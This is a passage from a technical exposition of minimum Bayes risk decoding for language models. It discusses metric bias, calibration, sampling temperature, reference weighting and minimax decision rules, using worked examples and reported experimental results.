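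Wu and colleagues found that MBR did better than best-of-*n* with all six judges they tried. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, MBR raised the average score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, by 0.41, compared with 0.06 for best-of-*n*. They suggest two explanations but did not test them. Judges may be more accurate when they have an answer to compare with, and averaging many scores may smooth out individual mistakes.

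Human ratings of English-to-German translations show the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, beam search averaged 4.47 and MBR with BLEURT averaged 4.67. Choosing from the same kind of samples with either of two reference-free metrics averaged 4.05 and 3.44, and some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source sentence. Random samples include some very bad translations. MBR gives these low scores because they differ from the other samples, whereas a reference-free metric scores them without that comparison.

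### Losses on an extracted structure

Often only part of a text matters, such as a list of names or a set of facts. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert each sampled output into such a structure and define the loss on it. For several combinations of structure and loss, a formula gives the best answer directly.

| Structure | Loss | Best answer |
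|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 if the labels differ | The most probable label |
| Set of items | Number of items in only one of the two sets | Every item with a probability of at least one half |
| Graph of facts | Number of facts in only one of the two graphs | Every fact with a probability of at least one half |
| Vector of length 1 | 1 minus the cosine similarity | The average vector, rescaled to length 1 |
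| Probabilities of several outcomes | Kullback–Leibler divergence | The average of the probabilities |

The rules for sets and graphs are the same as the thresholding rule for Hamming distance. As with Goodman's fifth tree, the best answer may be one that the model did not produce.

Tomov and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from four Gemma and Qwen models. On questions with several correct answers, Gemma 3 4B's answer sets had an average Hamming loss of 0.892 with beam search. Choosing the best of the sampled sets reduced this to 0.838, and computing the best set directly reduced it to 0.729. The corresponding losses for Qwen3 30B were 0.581, 0.551 and 0.525. On single-answer trivia, where the rule is a majority vote, the rule did no better than beam search for Gemma 3 4B. In translation, the computed answer is a vector, not a sentence, so they returned the sample closest to it. The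 COMET scores were almost the same as for beam search.

The choice of loss still matters. Suppose someone asks which oceans border the United States, and the model's answers are {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}, each with probability one third. No ocean's probability reaches one half, so the best answer under Hamming loss is the empty set, with an expected loss of 1 compared with 4/3 for any single ocean. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a useful way for a system to abstain when it is too uncertain. But if F1 is the utility, the empty set has an expected utility of 0, a single ocean has 1/3, and all three together have 1/2. The system would then name all three, wrongly including the Indian Ocean. The designer therefore has to decide how bad an omission is compared with a false claim.

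The lowest expected loss is also a measure of uncertainty. It can't exceed the expected loss of the true answer, so a high value means the model's samples are, on average, far from the truth. In four of the five types of task, it predicted output quality better than the other uncertainty measures tested.

### Why selection inflates the score

Any metric is an imperfect measure of what users want. Its errors can depend on the reference, on the candidate or on the particular pair, so we can write the metric as

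*m*(*c*, *r*) = *u*(*c*, *r*) + *a*(*r*) + *b*(*c*) + *e*(*c*, *r*),

where *u* is the true utility. Errors *a*(*r*) that depend only on the reference don't affect the choice, as with the bonus for silence. Errors *e*(*c*, *r*) that vary independently from pair to pair tend to cancel in the average, which is the smoothing that Wu and colleagues describe. But a bias *b*(*c*), such as extra credit for fluent text, is the same against every reference, and averaging leaves all of it in place.

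Choosing the highest score then favours candidates with a high bias as well as good ones. If quality and bias are independent and normally distributed among the candidates, with equal standard deviations, we should expect half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate to be bias. If the standard deviation of bias is twice that of quality, we should expect four fifths to be bias. Adding candidates tends to raise the winning score but doesn't change these proportions.

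Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured the inflation for English-to-German translation, using 256 samples as both candidates and references. Choosing by COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5. Choosing by BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4. Most of the other scores rose by less; choosing by COMET, for example, raised BLEURT by 3.3 points. The improvement is thus typically modest but looks much larger on the metric used for selection.

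One of their examples shows a clearer failure. With chrF as the utility, MBR chose a German sentence about postponing a meeting that used "postponieren", which isn't a normal German word but shares many letters with the English "postpone". The sentence scored higher than the ordinary translation on chrF but lower on COMET and BLEURT.

### What human raters found

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection isn't a sufficient precaution. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with a wide range of metrics. Raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing with a single learned metric generally gave no improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases the raters found the chosen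 translations significantly worse, although other learned metrics had scored them as significantly better.

The ratings for Chinese user reviews translated into English show where the losses came from. The figures are average penalty points per passage, so lower is better.

| Method | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
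| MBR with several metrics | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

MetricX selection more than halved the fluency errors and nearly doubled the accuracy errors. In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. In the translation MetricX selected, the seller says the item is out of stock. This translation reads well, and MetricX rated it above the greedy translation even when Kovacs and colleagues gave the metric a human reference.

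MetricX itself was a weak guide to which of these translations was better, so using samples as references was probably not the main problem. Kovacs and colleagues compared its scores with the human ratings, using either one human reference or the 128 samples. The samples gave the higher correlation in five of the six language pairs, but the correlations were low either way, between 0.07 and 0.29.

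Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that earlier human evaluations favoured MBR with a single learned metric. On English-to-German news, professional translators gave beam search 2.03 penalty points per sentence, while MBR received 1.66 with BLEURT as the utility, 1.86 with BLEU and 2.14 with chrF. The translators preferred the translations chosen with BLEURT to those from beam search despite much lower BLEU scores (25.4 against 34.3), so a fall in word overlap is weak evidence that quality has fallen.

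That success depended on the translation model. With a model of 93 million parameters instead of 375 million, BLEURT selection lowered the average human rating from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6, even though the BLEURT score rose. The smaller model's samples were worse, and BLEURT was a poor guide to choosing among them.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that Gemini, by contrast, had little fluency left to gain, so the metric's bias outweighed the remaining benefit. Raters already preferred its greedy translations to those of professional translators. The study used one translation model and one rater per translation, so the result may not hold for every system. Still, when a model is very weak or very strong, its outputs can have few real differences in quality that a metric can detect.

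### Mixing metrics and smoothing the scores

Combining several metrics was the most successful remedy in the human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates separately under each metric, then returned the candidate with the best average rank. A mixture of learned and word-overlap metrics produced significantly fewer errors than greedy decoding overall, and was the best method in five of the six language pairs. If metrics have different biases, a candidate that scores too well under one will usually rank lower under the others. For example, the out-of-stock translation scored poorly under two other learned metrics, and the mixture didn't choose it.

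Averaging ranks across metrics avoids having to put the metrics on a common scale, but it ignores how large the differences in score are. Adding a losing candidate can also change which of the others wins, as in elections that add up ranks. A weighted sum of the metrics has neither defect and is itself a utility, but someone has to choose the weights.

Soetedjo and colleagues instead try to reduce the noise in a single metric. They put the utilities in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each reference, then use singular value decomposition to write the table as a sum of simple patterns. Each entry in a pattern is the product of a number for its candidate and a number for its reference. They keep only the strongest one, two or three patterns, assuming that these contain the real agreement and the rest is noise. Then they average each row as before.

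When BLEURT was the utility, using one pattern raised the average of the other metrics by 0.21 standard deviations and lowered BLEURT from 61.1 to 60.1. The average rose by 0.12 with two patterns and by 0.06 with three. When BLEU was the utility, the method lowered the average of the other metrics in all three versions. In one failure, it chose a German question about whether the customer must pay "duties or duties".

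Gains are likely to be modest because simplifying the table only reweights the references. If each column of *V* holds one kept pattern's numbers for the references, the simplified table is the original multiplied by *VV*ᵀ. Its row averages are therefore, up to a common factor, weighted averages of the original utilities, with weights that add up to 1, although some can be negative. Reweighting can reduce errors that depend on the reference, but a bias *b*(*c*) that is the same against every reference remains in full. A second metric with a different bias can offset it.

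### Checking a result

An evaluation needs at least one measure that wasn't used in the selection and doesn't resemble the utility. Two learned metrics may be too similar for one to serve as a check on the other, and word overlap can penalise a good paraphrase, so human raters have to decide when the two types of metric disagree. Asking raters to score accuracy and fluency separately is worth the effort, because a gain in one can accompany a larger loss in the other, as in the Chinese reviews.

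Some signs of a poor utility are easy to check. If the chosen outputs are consistently shorter or longer than random samples from the same model, the utility is probably responsible. Another sign is generic text, with a higher share of common words than the samples.

Wrong names and numbers are more serious and harder to spot in an average score. Bertsch and colleagues cite a finding by Amrhein and Sennrich that MBR with COMET makes more of these errors because COMET isn't sensitive enough to them. A designer can test for this before using a metric by changing one detail in a good output and scoring it again. With B as the reference, a copy of B with "Tuesday" changed to "Thursday" has an F1 0.20 lower than B's own, while the shorter but correct D has an F1 0.50 lower.

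## Choosing the distribution over references

In the meeting example, the model gives silence a probability of 0.30. This number could reflect uncertainty about the right reply, disagreement among people, or a tendency of the model. How strongly expected utility supports MBR depends on which of these it reflects.

### What the probabilities mean

Suppose first that there is one right reply, and 0.30 is the chance that it is silence. This is Savage's setting, with one unknown state of the world, so anyone willing to adopt the model's probabilities as their own can apply expected utility directly.

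Suppose instead that 30 people in 100 would have sent nothing and the other 70 would have chosen among the three wordings. If each person judges a reply by its closeness to their own, a candidate's expected utility is the group's average satisfaction, and MBR works like range voting. This average reflects ordinary uncertainty about who is reading if one reader comes from the group at random, but if everyone reads the same text, it adds up different people's satisfaction, which axioms about one person's gambles don't justify. The result can be a compromise that nobody would have written. If half an audience wants a technical explanation, half wants a simple one, and everyone rates a mixed version 0.6 and the wrong version 0, MBR chooses the mixed version.

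This reading also affects the utilities. Some people would have written D, but if they would be equally happy to receive B, that doesn't make B a worse reply, and the utility between the two should be 1 instead of 0.6.

The third possibility is that the model often returns an empty output because its training data contained blank replies. Its probabilities then describe only how often it produces each output, and the MBR choice is just its most typical output. Expected utility gives no reason to prefer that output unless the probabilities happen to match the facts or people's preferences.

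Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that researchers read the same distribution in the first two ways, often without saying which. If a model gives every answer the same probability, all the answers may be acceptable, or the model may be unreliable on that question. Most models learn by maximising the probability of one human answer per input. This can teach them some of the variation among people, but it gives them no separate way to represent doubt about their own correctness. Baan and colleagues recommend using the distribution for human variation and a separate method for predicting errors. They also warn that a distribution pooled across several groups may represent none of them.

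Researchers applying MBR to text usually target the human distribution, as Kumar and Byrne did. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees that depend on how close the model's distribution is to the human one, in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the example has the reply "The meeting is on Thursday" in place of silence, still with a probability of 0.30, and Thursday is correct. If the wrong day has a utility of 0, the table of utilities doesn't change. B still has an expected utility of 0.57 and the Thursday reply has 0.30, so MBR returns the wrong day, whereas MAP would have returned the right one. Combining the three wordings, which helped in the original example, causes the error here.

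Drawing more samples makes the error more likely. Tuesday has a majority in ten samples about 85% of the time, and in 100 samples almost always.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten independent witnesses each pick the right one of two equally likely days 70% of the time, and all ten say Tuesday, the odds in favour of Tuesday are nearly 5,000 to 1. But ten samples from one model share the same training and the same mistakes, so their agreement shows only that the model gives Tuesday a high probability, not how often such answers are right.

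### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. For free text, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) first groups outputs with the same meaning and adds up their probabilities. B, C and D then count as a single answer, Tuesday, with probability 0.70. A calibrated model can still be wrong about this meeting, since about 30% of its leading answers with that probability should be wrong.

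Nakkiran and colleagues explain why ordinary training can produce this. Suppose a model gives its leading answer 70% probability on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the training loss, so training should close the gap. To make this adjustment, the network has to compute, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up at that answer.

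They tested the idea by drawing 50 answers per question from models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whatever their size. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one family, a version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between answers was significantly miscalibrated.

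Reasoning before answering also disturbed calibration, sometimes in the opposite direction, toward underconfidence. On grade-school maths, the most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the samples disagreed with it. This doesn't harm a majority vote, which depends only on which answer is most common, but it could lead a system to abstain too often, or to hedge when the loss gives partial credit.

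Samples from a single prompt can miss some of a model's uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording the question accounted for a larger share of the variation in the Llama 2 chat model's answers than in the base model's. Repeated samples from one wording would therefore miss more of the variation in the chat model's answers.

Training can also target agreement directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to each training question, rewards the correct ones, and adds a second reward for making agreement between answers track correctness. If it succeeds, it changes the model so that a vote among its samples is better evidence of the correct answer.

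### Judging probabilities by the decisions they lead to

Calibration alone doesn't make probabilities useful. If silence is right for 30% of messages, a system that gives it 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and can't tell one message from another. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, therefore recommend scoring probabilities by the decisions they lead to. For a distribution *q* and a right answer *r*, the score is

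*S*(*q*, *r*) = *L*(*c*\*(*q*), *r*),

where *c*\*(*q*) is the candidate with the lowest expected loss under *q*. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that no distribution has a better average score than the one the right answers actually come from.

Suppose a second system assigns silence a probability of 99% on 30 of every 100 messages, and silence is right for 27 of them. It assigns silence a probability of 1% on the other 70, and silence is right for 3 of those. This system is overconfident, because its 99% should be 90%. The table shows each system's average loss per message when it chooses between staying silent and sending a message. An unnecessary message has a loss of 1.

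| System | Missing message has a loss of 1 | Missing message has a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives silence 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gives silence 99% or 1% | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Same system, corrected to 90% or 4.3% | 0.06 | 0.30 |

With equal losses, the overconfident system is five times better than the calibrated one. When a missing message is 20 times as bad, the overconfident system is twice as bad as the calibrated one, because silence seems worth the risk at 99% but not at 90%. Correcting the probabilities removes this extra loss. Ferrer and Ramos explain that calibrated probabilities lead to the best decisions one can make from a system's output, though someone with access to the original messages might do better.

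They conclude that calibration is a diagnostic for developers, and that average scores should decide which system is better. A score based on one loss can't detect errors that leave the choice unchanged. For general use they suggest stricter rules such as the logarithmic loss, −ln *q*(*r*), which in effect averages over many possible losses.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) found that much better probabilities barely affected the result. They generated 64 reviews of each scientific paper and chose the review with the highest expected utility, averaging over the scores the paper might deserve instead of over other reviews. With one model, this raised the rating of how actionable the reviews were from 1.92 to 2.26 on a four-point scale. Their score predictor was right only 32.6% of the time, partly because reviewers disagree.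 A predictor that used the human reviews was right 58.6% of the time, but it did not significantly change the quality of the chosen reviews.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

The simplest way to change the reference distribution is to change how the model samples. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing the scores by a *temperature* *T* before this conversion has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. Temperatures below 1 concentrate probability on the likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 spread it more evenly.

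Applied to the whole replies in the meeting example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and raises silence from 0.30 to 0.35. B still wins, with an expected utility of 0.54. At 0.25, silence has 0.463 and B's expected utility is 0.456, so MBR stays silent. As the temperature approaches zero, MBR turns into MAP. (Real systems apply the temperature to each token, which changes the probabilities of whole texts somewhat differently.)

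Whether this improves the estimate depends on how the designer chooses *T*. Ferrer and Ramos describe fitting it to minimise logarithmic loss on examples the model did not train on, which moves the probabilities towards those of real answers. A temperature chosen because the outputs look better may only narrow the distribution. Changing the temperature of the answer probabilities does not affect a vote between final answers, because the order of the probabilities stays the same.

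Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and *epsilon sampling* drops every token below a fixed probability. Neither estimates the model's own distribution correctly, but the result may be closer to the distribution of human-written text.

Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, tested this by changing only the pseudo-references. For each of 1,000 news sentences in four translation directions, they fixed 100 candidates and compared several ways of generating 100 pseudo-references. Averaged over the four directions, the chosen translations scored 86.2 on COMET with nucleus sampling at 0.9, 86.0 with epsilon sampling and 85.9 with unmodified sampling. Stricter nucleus sampling at 0.6 scored 85.8, and references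 from beam search scored 85.6. Mild truncation helped slightly, while heavy truncation hurt. Ordinary beam search scored lower than all of these, at 84.2, but COMET was also the utility used to choose the MBR translations.

The ranking fits the idea that pseudo-references should resemble human translations. If they do, a real human translation should not stand out among them. Ohashi and colleagues represented each translation by its utilities against all the candidates, then measured the distance from the human translation to its 50 nearest pseudo-references. Shorter distances went with better MBR results, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94 in absolute value. The total probability of the samples, which earlier work had suggested as a guide, correlated only weakly with MBR results, and in the wrong direction.

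Each correlation covers only six sampling set-ups, so its exact value means little. When the measure used all 100 pseudo-references instead of the nearest 50, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.37. Ohashi and colleagues suspect that outliers distorted the distances, and infer that some pseudo-references can be far from the human translation as long as the rest are close.

### Undoing label smoothing

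Label smoothing gives a clear reason to lower the temperature, because it trains a model to spread its probability over more tokens. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *DC-MBR*, show how a small change per token compounds over a sentence. If smoothing moves 10% of the probability away from each correct token, the probability of a 30-token translation falls from 1 to 0.9^30, or about 4%. With 20% smoothing, it falls to about 0.1%. Beam search is largely unaffected because the correct token is still the most probable one at each step, but random samples contain many errors.

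Their remedy, distributional cooling, lowers the temperature during sampling. In the ideal case, where each position has one correct token and smoothing shares a probability λ equally among the other *V* − 1 tokens, a temperature can convert one smoothing level exactly into another. To get from λ₁ to λ₂, it must be

*T* = ln[(*V* − 1)(1 − λ₁)/λ₁] / ln[(*V* − 1)(1 − λ₂)/λ₂].

The formula printed in *DC-MBR* omits the factor *V* − 1, so it is correct only for a vocabulary of two tokens. With 32,000 tokens, reducing the smoothing from 10% to 1% requires a temperature of about 0.84. At a temperature of 0.5, the default in the experiments, the wrong tokens have a combined probability of less than one in a million.

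A sentence often has several good continuations, and cooling changes the balance between those too. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of two acceptable words change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. Cooling corrects the artificial spread but also removes some of the genuine variation.

The table shows results for English to German, with BLEURT as both the utility and the final score.

| Smoothing | Beam search | MBR, 10 samples | Cooled, 10 samples | MBR, 50 samples | Cooled, 50 samples |
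|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| 10% | 64.2 | 41.0 | 67.9 | 52.1 | 69.4 |
| 20% | 64.9 | 24.0 | 68.3 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
| 30% | 64.6 | 17.1 | 68.3 | 21.0 | 69.8 |

Most of the gain came from better candidates. Yan and colleagues also set separate temperatures for candidates and references, using ten samples and 10% smoothing. Changing the candidates' temperature made a difference of about 20 points, compared with about 1.5 for the references' temperature. The lowest temperature was not generally best for either. References needed a balance between quality and variety, and with 250 samples from an unsmoothed model, only a milder reduction in temperature helped.

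### Weighting references by their probability

Ordinary MBR counts samples, so a reference that appears twice has twice the weight. *Model-based MBR*, proposed by Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023) in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, removes duplicates and weights each remaining reference by the probability the model gives it:

choice = argmax Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *u*(*c*, *r*), summing over the distinct sampled references *r*.

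Suppose ten samples in the meeting example contain A four times, B once, C three times and D twice. Weighting the references by their counts gives B an expected utility of 0.46 and C 0.48, so C is chosen by chance. Weighting them by probability gives the exact values, 0.57 for B and 0.55 for C, because all four possible references appeared.

Jinnai and colleagues prove that even when the samples miss some references, these weights have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's distribution among all distributions limited to the sampled references. This divergence, *D*, is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The error in expected utility is at most the largest possible utility times √(2*D*).

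That guarantee is weak for long texts. For model-based weights, *D* is −ln *m*, where *m* is the total probability of the sampled references. If utilities are between 0 and 1, the limit on the error is informative only when it is below 1, which requires *m* to be above about 0.61. In every test, the 1,000 translations that Eikema and Aziz sampled per sentence had a total probability below 0.61 on average.

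Weighting by probability causes a more serious problem when all the samples are different, as they often are in translation. Likely references are already sampled more often, so the weighting counts their probability twice. The average is then roughly over a distribution proportional to *p*(*r* | *x*)², which is the model's distribution over whole texts at a temperature of 0.5. A sample that is e^5 times as probable as another gets about 148 times the weight, so a few references can dominate the average. Model-based MBR therefore improves the estimate when the samples cover most of the probability, but otherwise averages over a sharper distribution than the model's.

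Sharpening can still help. In German-to-English translation with epsilon sampling, model-based weights raised BLEU from 31.3 to 32.0 with four samples, and from 35.8 to 35.9 with 256. But with unmodified sampling, they lowered it from 24.3 to 23.8 with four samples, and from 31.0 to 30.7 with 64. For restaurant descriptions written from lists of facts, the score fell from 22.3 to 16.1.

The weights also carry over the model's preference for short texts. On one set of news summaries, the average length fell from 87% to 78% of the human summaries' length, and the overlap score fell slightly. Multiplying each weight by e for every token in the reference raised the length to 85% and the overlap score above that of ordinary MBR. This correction replaces the model's distribution with an assumed human distribution, which is the model's with the length preference removed.

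References can be weighted without using the model's probabilities. Sakai and colleagues gave more weight to references against which the candidates scored well overall. Results improved steadily as this weight increased with BLEU and BERTScore, but the effect varied between tasks with chrF and COMET. Such weights favour references that resemble the typical candidate, regardless of how likely they are to be right, so a large group of similar wrong answers would gain even more influence.

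### Averaging over uncertain parameters

All these adjustments start from a single trained model. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, are themselves uncertain, because other values would fit the training data about as well and might give different answers to a new question. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, average over these possibilities:

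*p*(*r* | *x*) = average of *p*_θ(*r* | *x*) over parameters θ drawn from *q*(θ).

Here *q*(θ) approximates the probability of each set of parameters given the training data. In practice, the system samples outputs from several models and pools them as references.

In the earlier example, the meeting is really on Thursday. Suppose three equally plausible models assign Tuesday probabilities of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.25, which average 0.45. If the three Tuesday wordings keep their original proportions, B's expected utility falls to 0.37, below the Thursday reply's 0.55, so MBR now chooses the right day. If all three models had assigned Tuesday 0.70, the average would also have been 0.70, and MBR would still have chosen the wrong day.

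To match this definition, the models' probabilities have to be averaged over whole texts. Suppose a reply has two tokens, and one model gives each token a probability of 0.9 while another gives each 0.1. The whole reply then has probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging the models at each token instead gives the reply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the two methods produce different distributions. Daheim and colleagues tried both, and averaging by token did better in some tests, particularly when beam search produced the outputs.

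One experiment compared using one model with using four, keeping the number of utility calculations equal. For a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model translating English into German, BLEU rose from 19.7 to 20.9 with four variants from one training run and to 21.2 with four separate runs. For smaller models trained from scratch on another English–German data set, BLEU was 24.3 with either one model or four variants, and 24.7 with four separate runs. The gains were larger when the models' outputs differed more. Four separate runs take four times as much computation to train as the variants, which all come from one run.

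This adjustment has the clearest basis in expected utility of those discussed here, because the theory requires averaging over every unknown. How much it improves the estimate depends on how well *q*(θ) describes which parameters are plausible. Pooling outputs from unrelated language models applies the same idea more loosely, and weighting the models equally treats them as equally trustworthy. Pooling three such models raised BLEU for German to English to 29.1, from an average of 24.6 for the single models, but used nine times as many utility calculations.

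## Averaging over references or guarding against the worst one

In the meeting example, MBR returns B, which has a 30% chance of being useless. Suppose the assistant can also send a generic reply E, "The calendar has the details." This does little harm if silence was right and gives some help otherwise, so let its utility be 0.45 against every reference. The model never produces E, so E has no probability as a reference. MBR still returns B, because B's expected utility is 0.57 and E's is 0.45. A cautious designer might still prefer E, and can get it either by changing the utility or by replacing the average with another criterion.

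### Caution inside expected utility

A concave utility makes each further improvement count for less than the one before. If we take the square root of every utility in the example, the values for B change from 0, 1, 0.8 and 0.6 to 0, 1, 0.894 and 0.775. B's expected utility is then 0.629 and E's is 0.671, so E wins. The rule is still MBR, so the probabilities still matter. If silence became less likely and the other references kept the same relative probabilities, B would win again once the probability of silence fell below about 0.25.

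Taking the square root assumes that the user is more averse to risk than the original utilities imply. Under the original utilities, E is as good as a 45% chance of a perfect reply and a 55% chance of a useless one. Under the square root, the user would need a 67% chance of a perfect reply to give up E. If the designer found the original utilities by asking about gambles like these, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction requires, they already include the user's attitude to risk, and the square root would count it twice. If the utilities are just scores from an evaluation metric, a concave transformation may bring them closer to what the user wants.

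### Dropping the average

Minimax selection ignores the probabilities and picks the candidate whose lowest utility is highest. B's lowest utility is 0 and E's is 0.45, so minimax picks E, and would do so even if the probability of silence were one in a million.

We can make averaging more cautious by replacing each utility *u* with −e^(−λ*u*) and maximising the expected value. A larger λ means more caution, and E already has the highest expected value at λ = 2. As λ grows without limit, the choice approaches minimax over all references with positive probability.

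Unlike MBR, minimax depends only on the order of the utilities, so taking square roots or 8th powers of all of them never changes its choice. But that order includes comparisons between references, so a bonus given to every candidate for one reference can change the choice. The bonus of 5 for every candidate when silence is right, which made no difference to MBR, would raise B's lowest utility to 0.6 and make minimax return B. Such bonuses don't affect Savage's variant, which minimises the worst regret.

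Without E, minimax can't choose between A, B, C and D, because each has a lowest utility of 0. Picking one at random, with suitable probabilities, would guarantee an expected utility of about 0.43 whatever the right reply is. In the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) points out that robust rules can favour such random choices, which conflicts with wanting the same input to produce the same output.

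### When the probabilities are in doubt

The strongest argument for a worst-case rule is that the probabilities are bad, since ignoring good ones is hard to defend. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) studied situations where many reasonable people refuse to act on any single set of probabilities. The *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* calls these situations "ambiguous" and describes their information as scanty, unreliable or conflicting.

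The usual illustration has two urns of 100 balls. The first contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and the second contains black and red balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn has the chosen colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer the first urn to the second. No probabilities fit these preferences, because the probability of drawing black from the second urn would have to be below one half, and so would the probability of drawing red, but the two must add up to 1.

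Ellsberg found that people in these situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, though they don't expect the worst. One way to express this is to score each candidate by (1 − *w*) times its expected utility plus *w* times its lowest utility. In the meeting example, E scores higher than B when *w* exceeds about 0.21.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, instead use a set of probability distributions. The decision maker finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The table applies this rule to ranges for the probability of silence, keeping the other three references in their original proportions.

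| Probability of silence | Lowest expected utility of A | Of B | Of E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 | B |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.45 | B |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.45 | E |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | E |

The rule reduces to MBR when the range contains a single distribution and to minimax when it contains every possible distribution. In the second row, B beats E under every distribution in the range, which *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats as a reason to prefer B that anyone should accept. In the third row, B is better for most of the range and E for the rest, so choosing E depends on deciding to compare worst cases.

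Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms that weaken independence. Mixing two options with a third must preserve their order only when the third has the same value in every state. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone indifferent between betting on black and red in the second urn may prefer to let a coin decide, because this gives exactly a one in two chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Preferences that satisfy their axioms always correspond to some set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler see this as support for Wald's minimax rule, which he had recommended when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

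The axioms don't specify how large the set should be, but data can. Suppose people have answered *n* messages like this one, and their answers fall into *k* types. Simeone gives a radius

*r* = √[(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)]

such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true distribution differs from the observed frequencies by moving at most *r* of the probability from some answers to others. Let the frequencies match the example's probabilities and let δ be 0.05. With 100 answers, *r* is 0.17. The worst case for B moves 0.17 from B to silence, which lowers B's expected utility to 0.40, so the rule chooses E. With 1,000 answers, *r* is 0.05, B's worst case is 0.52, and the rule chooses B. These have to be people's answers, not samples from the model.

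### The expected-utility reply

A defender of expected utility can accept that the probability of silence is uncertain and still average over its possible values. If it could equally well be anything from 0.10 to 0.50, the average is 0.30 and B is the best choice. The maxmin rule also evaluates the candidates under incompatible beliefs, using a probability of silence of 0.10 for A and 0.50 for B. And anyone free to choose a colour in Ellsberg's second urn can choose it by tossing a coin, which gives the same odds as the first urn, so there is no reason to pay extra for the first.

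Economists still disagree about whether it is rational to guard against the worst case. Nehring reports that Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in 2009 that theories of ambiguity aversion fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Nehring agrees with them, but holds that a rational person should aim for robustness, even if that means giving up some consistency between choices.

For a system that answers many messages, the case for E is strongest when the system's designer has evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong but doesn't know in which direction. A designer who does know should correct the probabilities instead.

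### Deciding which references to admit

Minimax requires choosing a list of references instead of their probabilities, and the winner depends on that list. If silence is on the list, E wins. If only B, C and D are on it, B wins with a lowest utility of 0.6. If every possible text is on it, each candidate has no utility against some text, so the rule can't choose between them.

*Conformal prediction* builds the list from data. The designer takes *n* inputs with known right answers and, for each, computes 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. With *n* = 99 and an accepted error rate α of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest of these numbers. For a new input, the list, or *prediction set*, contains every reference for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the cut-off. The set will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time if the new input is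 exchangeable with the old ones (roughly, if it comes from the same source).

The guarantee is an average over inputs, so the set can fail more often on difficult inputs. The result also depends on what counts as a reference. In the meeting example, silence is the most probable single text, so a stricter cut-off removes the three useful wordings before it removes silence. If the designer first groups the texts by meaning, Tuesday becomes more probable than silence. A cut-off between their probabilities leaves only the Tuesday wordings, and minimax returns B.

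### A risk-averse rule with a guarantee

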